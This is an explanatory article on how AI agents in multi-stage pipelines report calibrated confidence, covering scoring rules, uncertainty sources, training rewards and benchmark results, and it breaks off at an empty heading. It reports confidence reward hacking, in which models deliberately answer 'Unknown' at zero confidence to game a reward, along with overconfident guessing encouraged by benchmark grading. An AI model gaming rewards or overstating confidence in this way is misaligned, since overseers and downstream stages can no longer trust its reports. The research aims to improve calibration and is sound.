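# Reporting calibrated uncertainty between AI agents and to human overseers in multi-stage pipelines

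## What a report between AI agents contains and how its confidence is scored

Calibrated uncertainty reporting is the practice of attaching to a result a probability that matches how often such results turn out to be correct. It has become a practical concern in artificial intelligence because developers now connect language model agents into pipelines, where each stage builds on earlier results. A language model works as an agent when software lets it act over several steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter and reading what they return. At every hand-off, an upstream stage sends a report to a downstream stage, and often a person sees only the last report. Any stage can be wrong, so each reader needs some indication of how far to rely on the report.

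A developer might use a pipeline of three agents to find out what one unit in a language model responds to. A unit that becomes active on drug dosages, for example, could serve as an alarm for medical advice. The first agent, the proposer, reads the passages on which the unit is most active and proposes that it responds to drug dosages. The second, the tester, writes new sentences with and without dosages, records the unit's activity, and tries switching the unit off to see whether the model's output changes. The third, the summariser, writes a short finding for the developer. If the unit is active on most of the dosage sentences but also on some recipe quantities, and the switching-off experiment crashes, the summariser may still tell the developer only that the unit detects drug dosages.

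The example is invented, but researchers already automate this kind of work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, a system that explains circuits, the small sub-networks responsible for a particular behaviour of a model. HYVE observes each component's activity, proposes a hypothesis about its role and tests the hypothesis by interfering with the component. It then summarises what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models on 84 circuits whose workings they already knew. HYVE described the circuit's task correctly in 83% of cases with the best model and 25% with the weakest.

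### The report and what its reader needs to know

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, write the report as a tuple of four parts:

report = (task, answer, evidence, confidence)

The task is the sub-question the agent received, the answer is its conclusion, and the evidence is the rationale behind that conclusion. The confidence is the agent's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the answer is correct. According to Fan and colleagues, most multi-agent systems leave this number out, so the downstream agent has to judge reliability from the prose alone.

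In the example, the tester could report that its task was to check whether the unit responds to drug dosages, and that its answer is yes, with a confidence of 0.7. Its evidence could be that the unit was active on 34 of 40 dosage sentences and on 9 of 40 recipe quantities. It could also report that the switching-off experiment crashed before it gave a result.

Both the number and the words are worth keeping. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that a number suits an automated reader, which can compare it with a threshold. A person learns more from being told which answers are still possible and what would decide between them.

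A reader of such a report needs to know whether the answer is right, whether the agent did the work that the evidence describes, and whether the report carries forward the doubts of earlier stages. The confidence figure covers only whether the answer is right, and a correct answer does not prove that the agent did the work. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of their circuits and let Claude Code choose its own procedure. HYVE described individual components better, but both systems identified the circuit's overall task about 77% of the time, so grading only the task descriptions would have shown no difference between them. Yet Claude Code had interfered with a component in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it inferred the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model.

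Doubts from earlier stages can also get lost. Each HYVE test ends in a binary verdict, support or refute. If three rounds pass without a supported hypothesis, HYVE keeps the latest one as a tentative explanation. Code errors sometimes prevent a proper test of the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest test plans of the four models, but only 52% of its code executions finished without an error. Unless the "tentative" label is passed on with the hypothesis, later stages can't distinguish a guess whose experiment crashed from a tested finding. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend that failed and incomplete experiments stay visible for human review.

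### Calibration and discrimination

Scoring a confidence figure requires a record of how the answers turned out. Write c for the stated confidence and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for a correct answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. An agent is calibrated if, for every value p that it states,

P(y = 1 | c = p) = p

When an agent is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it reports at 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is a separate property and describes how well the confidence figures separate correct answers from wrong ones.

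Suppose the developer asks for proposals about 20 units, checks them all by hand, and finds 12 correct. Three versions of the proposer give the same 20 answers with different confidence figures. Agent A attaches 0.6 to every report. Agent B attaches 0.9 to ten reports, of which nine are correct, and 0.3 to the other ten, of which three are correct. Agent C attaches 0.95 to every report. A and B are both calibrated on this record, and C is badly overconfident.

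The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the reports into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

Here N is the number of reports, nₖ the number in bin k, accₖ the share of those that are correct, and confₖ their mean confidence. A and B both have an ECE of 0, and C has an ECE of 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35.

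ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an agent attaches 0.3 to ten reports, of which nine are correct, and 0.9 to another ten, of which three are correct. With a separate bin for each value, its ECE is 0.6. With one wide bin, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that the choice of bins can change which method scores best. Small samples also add noise. If each report an agent marks 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct, exactly nine out of ten will be correct only about 39% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated agent usually shows some error over a handful of reports.

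The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ · P(c⁺ = c⁻)

where c⁺ is the confidence on a correct answer and c⁻ the confidence on a wrong one. The 12 correct and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs. Under Agent B, the correct answer has the higher confidence in 9 × 7 = 63 pairs, and the two tie in 9 × 1 + 3 × 7 = 30 pairs. That gives (63 + 15) / 96, or about 0.81. Agents A and C produce nothing but ties, so both score 0.5, no better than guessing.

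This difference determines whether the next stage can use the figures. Suppose the tester has time to recheck ten of the 20 proposals. With Agent B's reports, the tester can recheck the ten with low confidence, which contain seven of the eight errors. With Agent A's reports, the tester can only pick at random and will find four errors on average. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that a constant confidence equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers to doubt.

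Fan and colleagues tried this kind of selection in a question-answering pipeline. They sent the 20% of final answers with the lowest confidence back for another round of search, and accuracy rose by 0.74 percentage points. Sending back a random 20% lowered accuracy by 0.17 points, because a second search sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The gain is modest, partly because a recheck by the same system does not always fix the error it finds.

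### The Brier score and why it rewards honesty

The Brier score reflects calibration and discrimination together. It takes its name from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that meteorologists had argued for over half a century about how to grade a forecast, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. For reports that are either right or wrong, the score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

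Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Agent A scores (12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) / 20 = 0.24. Agent B's high-confidence reports contribute 9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² = 0.9 and its low-confidence reports contribute 3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3² = 2.1, so it scores 3.0 / 20 = 0.15. Agent C scores (12 × 0.05² + 8 × 0.95²) / 20, or about 0.36.

| Agent | Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
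| B | 0.9 on ten, 0.3 on ten | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.95 on all 20 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

These numbers follow from a standard decomposition, which Lin and colleagues trace to a 1973 paper by Murphy. The Brier score equals a miscalibration term, minus a term for how well the agent separates easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. With 12 of 20 correct, the last term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for every agent. For Agent A, the other two terms are zero. Agent B subtracts 0.3² = 0.09, because each of its groups lies 0.3 away from the average success rate. Agent C adds 0.35², about 0.12, for its overconfidence.

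An agent that attaches 0.5 to every answer gets a Brier score of 0.25. Fan and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems before any training in confidence and found an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.37. The model's confidence figures ranked its answers well, but as probabilities they were worse than a constant 0.5. A downstream agent could have used them to sort reports by confidence, but it would often have gone wrong if it applied a fixed threshold such as "accept anything above 0.8".

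The Brier score also gives a reporter the right incentive. Suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the agent states q. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and otherwise it is q², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent cannot change p(1 − p) through what it states. The other term, (q − p)², is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the agent's only best policy is to state the true probability, whatever it is. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no statement has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse one. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It differs from the Brier score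 mainly in that its penalty for a confident error grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches 1.

Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the absolute gap |c − y| as a counterexample. Its expected value is p + (1 − 2p)q, a straight line in q, so the best statement is always 1 when p is above one half and 0 when p is below it. Agent C, at 0.41, would score better than Agent A, at 0.48, and training agents on this score would teach them to exaggerate. ECE and AUROC are also poor training targets. An agent can reach an ECE of 0 by stating its average success rate every time, as Agent A does. If Agent B halved all its figures to 0.45 and 0.15, its AUROC would stay at 0.81 while its Brier score worsened from 0.15 to 0.26. Fan and colleagues instead reward their agents with 1 minus the squared gap, provided the output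 has a valid format.

A proper scoring rule encourages an agent to report its best estimate, but it cannot make that estimate well informed. Agent A may be honestly reporting that it cannot tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. An agent that gets 95% of easy questions right and always states 0.95 earns a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than Agent B's, even though its stated confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same cases, and they caution that the usual correction, which rescales a score against a reference forecast, generally stops being proper. Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying calibrated figures for single steps is not guaranteed to give a calibrated figure for a whole run, which is one complete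 attempt at a task.

### Where the doubt comes from

The right response to a confidence of 0.6 depends on why the agent is uncertain, which the number alone doesn't show. Statisticians traditionally distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more information would remove. For example, the proposer has read 20 passages, and reading another 200 might settle the matter. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the task, so further reading can't remove it.

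Uncertainty can lie in the task itself, as research on neural networks shows. Many units respond to several unrelated concepts, so there may be no single answer to what a unit responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used a team of agents to split the behaviour of single units into distinct meanings, and found about five per unit in the four layers it examined of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. Published labels can have the same weakness. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attention head, a component that draws information from other positions in the text, which earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token" head. Across 150 text samples, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that rejects the label could be marked wrong against the published answer even if it describes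 the head accurately. This affects every score above, because each one assumes that answers have been correctly marked as right or wrong.

There is a formula for separating the two kinds. Imagine a collection of models that all fit the available data. In the version that Lin and colleagues present, the total uncertainty about an answer (its entropy) splits into two parts:

total = average uncertainty within each model + disagreement between the models

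If every model gives even odds on "dosages" and "numbers in general", the uncertainty comes from the task. If half of them put all their probability on one answer and half on the other, it comes from a lack of knowledge. A deployed language model is a single fixed set of weights, so there are no other models to compare it with. Applied literally, the formula would attribute all of its uncertainty to the task, including any that comes from a lack of knowledge, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as small ensembles.

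Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down for agents. One problem is that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. When only two models remain possible and they contradict each other, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined by disagreement, but close to its minimum if defined by the number of remaining models. Conversation also blurs the division, because an ambiguous request creates irreducible doubt for a system that must answer at once, but an agent that can ask a question can reduce that doubt. Kirchhof and colleagues still accept the two terms as shorthand, provided that authors define them. Their objection seems right for pipelines, where it is more useful to label a doubt by the action that would reduce it.

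Agents also bring in doubt from outside the model. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, express the total uncertainty of a run as the uncertainty in the initial request plus, for each turn, the uncertainty in the agent's action and the uncertainty in what the user or tool returns. What comes back is harder to estimate. When Oh and colleagues had an agent's model assign probabilities to messages from a simulated user, the results differed markedly from the probabilities under the model that had written them. Lin and colleagues list five sources of doubt and pair each with suitable responses. Applied to the three-agent example, they look like this:

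| Source of doubt | In the example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | The developer has not specified whether activity on recipe quantities matters | Ask the developer |
| Missing knowledge | The proposer has read too few passages | Retrieve more, or defer to someone who knows |
| Tools and environment | The switching-off experiment crashes or gives a different result each time | Repeat it, or check with another tool |
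| Errors from earlier steps | The proposer read activity from the wrong layer, and every later test inherits the mistake | Return to that step and redo the work |
| Other agents | The tester and the summariser run on the same model and share a blind spot, so they agree | Weigh claims by their independent support and keep dissenting views |

A single confidence score cannot show why an agent is uncertain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of web search, where an agent may be unsure which entity a source describes or whether two figures are comparable. A low score indicates that the answer is risky but omits what a downstream agent would need to choose a remedy. The paper also describes how partial evidence can turn into a clean intermediate result at a hand-off, so the next agent doesn't see the doubt.

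Splitting the confidence figure helps with at least one of the five sources. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompted agents for two figures at each step: confidence in the chosen action, and uncertainty about whether the request was fully specified. When the request uncertainty passed a threshold, the software made the agent ask for clarification. Matsnev tested this on shopping and simulated household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details by design. On the household tasks, averaged over five language models, the split raised F1 (a measure that penalises both needless questions and missed ones) by 73% compared with a method that used a single confidence figure. Real requests are rarely this clearly incomplete, so the gain in ordinary use may be smaller.

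A report can also state the kind of doubt in machine-readable form. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to answer gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence or conflicting policies, and the system escalates the case to a suitable person. For smaller ambiguities, the agent can ask a person a multiple-choice question, with a default answer that applies if no reply comes in time. The tester could use such a question to ask the developer whether the alarm must ignore recipes, then state its confidence for the interpretation the developer chose.

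## How a language model produces a confidence figure

A language model generates text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every position it computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software picks one. None of these is the probability that the finished answer is correct, so a developer who wants the proposer to report "drug dosages, 0.7" has to choose a way of getting the 0.7. Four methods work without any further training:

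| Method | What the developer needs | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a number or a phrase | Text output only | A few tokens |
| Read the probabilities of the answer tokens | Access to token probabilities | Almost none |
| Ask whether the answer is true and read the probability of "yes" | Access to token probabilities | One short query |
| Sample several answers and group them by meaning | Text output only | Several full answers, plus comparisons between them |

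Providers of commercial models often withhold token probabilities, so many developers can only ask the model how confident it is or sample several answers and compare them. Researchers with access to the model itself can also train a probe, a small classifier that estimates the chance of error from the model's internal activations.

### Asking for a number or a phrase

The simplest way to get a confidence figure from a model is to ask for one in the prompt. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, requesting an option from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100 for each. They told the models that 25 corresponds to a random guess. A model can also express doubt in words such as "probably", but a program has to convert these into numbers before it can use them.

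A language model generates its confidence figure as text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which is different from how often they are right. Stated figures also tend to cluster. In ConfidenceBench, nearly all of the figures from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, which gives a downstream stage little basis for ranking answers. Earlier work cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that prompt design also substantially changed calibration, so a developer who rewrites the prompt should measure calibration again.

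### Reading token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, the probability that the model gives to the token "B" can serve directly as its confidence in option B. Longer answers need some way of combining tokens. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the average:

confidence = (1/n) · Σᵢ P(tokenᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

Multiplying the probabilities instead gives the chance of that exact wording, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. Either way, the figure applies to one particular wording. If the proposer's model splits its probability between "drug dosages" and "amounts of medicine", each looks doubtful even though they mean the same thing.

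A model that reasons at length has usually settled on an answer before it writes the final one, so the answer tokens are highly probable whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani and colleagues measured this on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model was right 63% of the time, but its answer-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36. Their AUROC was 0.72, the best of the seven methods compared, so they were useful for ranking answers even though they were misleading as probabilities.

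Asking the model to judge its own answer avoids the problem of wording. The software shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues that found larger models were reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Those models predate today's reasoning models. The method's main weakness is that the model judges its own answer, so whatever produced a wrong answer can also make it look right. For example, if the proposer read activity from the wrong layer, those readings will still seem to support its conclusion when the model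 rechecks them.

### Sampling answers and measuring semantic entropy

The software usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Agreement among repeated answers is therefore a sign of confidence. Semantic entropy measures this agreement by meaning rather than exact wording, because two answers can say the same thing in different words. Lin and colleagues credit the idea to Kuhn and colleagues (2023) and Farquhar and colleagues (2024).

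The software first samples several answers to the question. A language model then compares them, and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. With pₖ as the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σₖ pₖ · ln pₖ

Suppose the software asks the proposer ten times what the unit responds to. Six answers mean "drug dosages", three mean "any number followed by a unit of measurement", and one means "recipe quantities". The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and ln 10, about 2.30, if all ten differed in meaning. If every answer were worded differently, entropy over strings would also be 2.30, even though six of the answers mean the same thing.

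Entropy measures spread, so a developer has to convert it before reporting it as a probability. The share of the largest group, here 0.6, is a simple substitute, but the developer still needs to check it against outcomes. Ten samples also take about ten times as much compute as one, which is manageable for a short answer but a lot when each answer takes an agent an hour of work.

Sampling can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. If all ten answers repeat the same misconception, the entropy is 0 and the answer looks certain. The opposite error occurs when a question has several right answers. If a unit has several distinct meanings, a proposer that names a different one each time looks unsure even if every answer is right.

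### Why ordinary training produces overconfidence

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If its probabilities were consistently too high or too low, rescaling them would reduce the prediction error that training minimises, so training tends to correct them. They reprint OpenAI's 2023 plots for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model's probabilities for options A to D were well calibrated. The probabilities were less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward.

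A calibrated pretrained model still makes mistakes. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that a finished product can avoid these errors by declining to answer when it is uncertain. However, later training tends to discourage models from declining.

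Developers often train models on human judgements of which answer is better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters' preference for confident, fluent answers becomes part of the reward. A plausible but made-up answer can then receive a higher reward than an admission that the model doesn't know.

Grading also pushes models to guess. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability p of being correct, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so a model that maximises its score should never abstain. Suppose an exam has 60 questions on which a model is right 90% of the time and 40 on which it is right 20% of the time. Answering everything earns 54 + 8 = 62 points on average, while abstaining on the 40 hard questions earns 54. The model that guesses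 ranks higher, although it gives 38 wrong answers instead of 6. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. In an example from their work described by IBM Think, IBM's news site, OpenAI's o4-mini seemed more accurate than a smaller GPT-5 model on a set of factual questions, but it guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and put the penalty in the instructions. The model should answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

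p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p > t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. In the example exam with t = 0.5, answering everything now earns 62 − 38 = 24 points and abstaining on the hard questions earns 54 − 6 = 48. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few specialised tests of honesty carry little weight against the leaderboards that developers compete on. Stating the threshold also makes the test fairer, since a single policy, answering whenever p exceeds t, is then best at every threshold. *Nature* published a version of the argument in May 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

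The calculation is sound, but it shows the best strategy under a given scoring system, not how much of any model's overconfidence comes from benchmarks. It also covers only the choice between answering and abstaining. Stated confidence is a simpler case. A reward based only on correctness doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so training does nothing to correct it. Damani and colleagues trained a model with such a reward, and it was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. At that accuracy, a model that stated 100% for every answer would get exactly the same three scores.

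### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that the stated figure counts. Their model reasons, gives an answer, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. With y again standing for the outcome, the reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The amount subtracted in each case is the Brier penalty, so for any given answer the best q is the true probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

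They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. For one comparison method, they trained a second copy of the model as a classifier that predicted from the question and answer whether the answer was correct.

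| Training and source of the figure | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
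| Correctness and Brier reward, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In a separate experiment on mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On unfamiliar questions, it had a lower ECE than every alternative, but at 0.21 the error was still large.

The choice of scoring rule matters because a model can get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under Damani's reward this scores 0, which is never better than p², the expected reward for an honest attempt with probability p of being correct. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is about −0.19, so a deliberate error, which still scores 0,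 gets a higher reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the loophole to the logarithmic penalty having no upper limit.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that a limit alone is not enough. If the Brier penalty counts double, it is still bounded, but an honest attempt earns 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below one half. They call the resulting behaviour confidence reward hacking and observed it in training. With a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions with paragraphs removed, accuracy changed as follows:

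| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 63% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier penalty | 53% | 10% |
| Correctness and logarithmic penalty | 20% | 2% |

The losses were proportionally greatest on hard questions, where a deliberate error is most advantageous. Some models eventually replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When Tan and colleagues removed the correctness reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset. However, the loophole did not always matter, since doubling the penalty had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of mathematical problems.

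Tan and colleagues also prove a link with the exam that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Suppose the examiner draws the threshold t at random and the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. The model then maximises its expected score, averaged over the thresholds, by stating its confidence honestly. If the examiner draws low thresholds more often than high ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the average score is exactly Damani's reward, so penalising wrong answers on an exam creates the same incentive as training a model with a Brier penalty.

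A designer can also choose whether to punish overconfidence or underconfidence more. In one of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested, a correct answer earns c, the stated confidence, and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). The expected reward is still highest when the model states the true probability, but overstating that probability lowers the expected reward more than understating it by the same amount. Models trained with such rewards tended to be less overconfident. This could suit a pipeline in which an undetected error does more harm than an unnecessary check. On one mathematical dataset, however, accuracy on easy problems fell from 53% to 33%. All these experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so they don't show how well the method works on the largest models.

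### Correcting the figures afterwards

Retraining is impossible for a developer who rents a model from a provider, but it is still possible to correct the figures. The developer collects questions with known answers, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, and fits a curve that converts one into the other. Temperature scaling uses a single adjustable number, T, and Platt scaling uses two, a and b:

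temperature scaling: c′ = σ(logit(c) / T)

Platt scaling: c′ = σ(a · logit(c) + b)

Here logit(c) = ln(c / (1 − c)), and σ is the inverse function, which turns the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and 0.80 becomes 0.67. Temperature scaling moves figures towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so if answers reported at 0.9 are correct 30% of the time, the developer needs the offset b in Platt scaling, which shifts the whole curve.

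Both methods keep the answers in the same order as long as T and a are positive, so they can improve calibration but not discrimination. Either method would turn each of Agent C's 0.95s in the earlier example into 0.6. Its reports would then be identical to Agent A's, which are calibrated but don't help find the errors.

The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. If the developer moves on to a language model whose units are harder to interpret, only 30% of the proposals may be correct. The corrected figure would still be 0.6, so the ECE would rise to 0.3. The separate classifier that Damani and colleagues tested is much more flexible because it reads the question and the answer, but its ECE still rose from 0.07 on familiar questions to 0.24 on unfamiliar ones. The ECE of a simple probe rose from 0.10 to 0.38. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of answers that contains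 the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, has the same limitation because its guarantee assumes that new questions resemble the old ones.

This is awkward in a pipeline because each stage determines what the next one receives. Replacing the proposer changes the hypotheses that reach the tester, so a correction fitted to the tester's old inputs may no longer hold. The developer should keep checking a sample of results by hand, and should refit the correction after any such change.

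### How current models score

Frontier models vary widely in calibration, and the same model can do well on one test and badly on another. In ConfidenceBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-5 was better calibrated at standard reasoning effort (0.117) than at low effort (0.141), but high effort brought no further gain (0.121). The models date from early 2026 or before, so the test does not cover the strongest ones now available.

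Results are less favourable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports a calibration error similar to ECE, but it squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. When the test first appeared, models had errors above 80 percentage points and accuracy below 10%. By November 2026 the leading entry had 55% accuracy and an error of 39 points, and the errors listed among the top ten ranged from 20 to 57. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces a February 2026 table that gives errors of 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the two models that did best in ConfidenceBench.

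Part of the difference comes from how the exam's creators chose the questions. They accepted only questions that several leading models had got wrong, which favours questions where a wrong answer looks convincing. Even a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions would look overconfident on a set selected this way. Mistakes in the answer key may add to the error. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Still, a pipeline that sends its hardest cases to a model selects them in a similar way, so good calibration on easier questions is weak evidence of how well calibrated the model will be on those cases.

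Developers also test whether a model declines to answer when it should. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports results for Mythos 5.1 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web search. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, which is the scoring Kalai and colleagues proposed with t = 0.5. Mythos 5.1 averaged 0.57 per question, slightly below its predecessor Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more wrong answers. Since the average score hardly changed, the additional answers were probably right about half the time, and under a stricter threshold such as t = 0.9 they would have lowered the score considerably.

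A model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative even on problems at the limit of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit removed 13 problems, the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714, which means that when a problem it solved was compared with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The model had already excluded the problems it thought it was least likely to solve, which makes the remaining ones harder to rank.

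## Whether stated confidence matches the model's internal state

When the tester reports a confidence of 0.7, the number might reflect an internal estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, or it might only be the kind of number that usually appears in such reports. If the model's internal estimate is better than the one it states, a developer could get better figures by reading that estimate directly or training the model to state it. Otherwise, better figures have to come from more evidence and outside checks.

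Calibration can't settle the question, because it compares confidence with outcomes. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes a separate measure called faithful calibration, which compares how decisive each sentence sounds to a reader with the model's internal confidence in it. For a response of L sentences,

F = 1 − (1/L) · Σₗ |dec(sₗ) − conf(sₗ)|

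where dec(sₗ) is the decisiveness of sentence l and conf(sₗ) the internal confidence, both between 0 and 1. F is 1 for a perfect match and 0.5 if the two are unrelated. Suppose the summariser writes two sentences that both sound 0.9 certain, while its internal confidence is 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. F is then 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. A report can score 1 and still be wrong, if the internal confidence is itself misplaced.

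### Reading likely error with a probe

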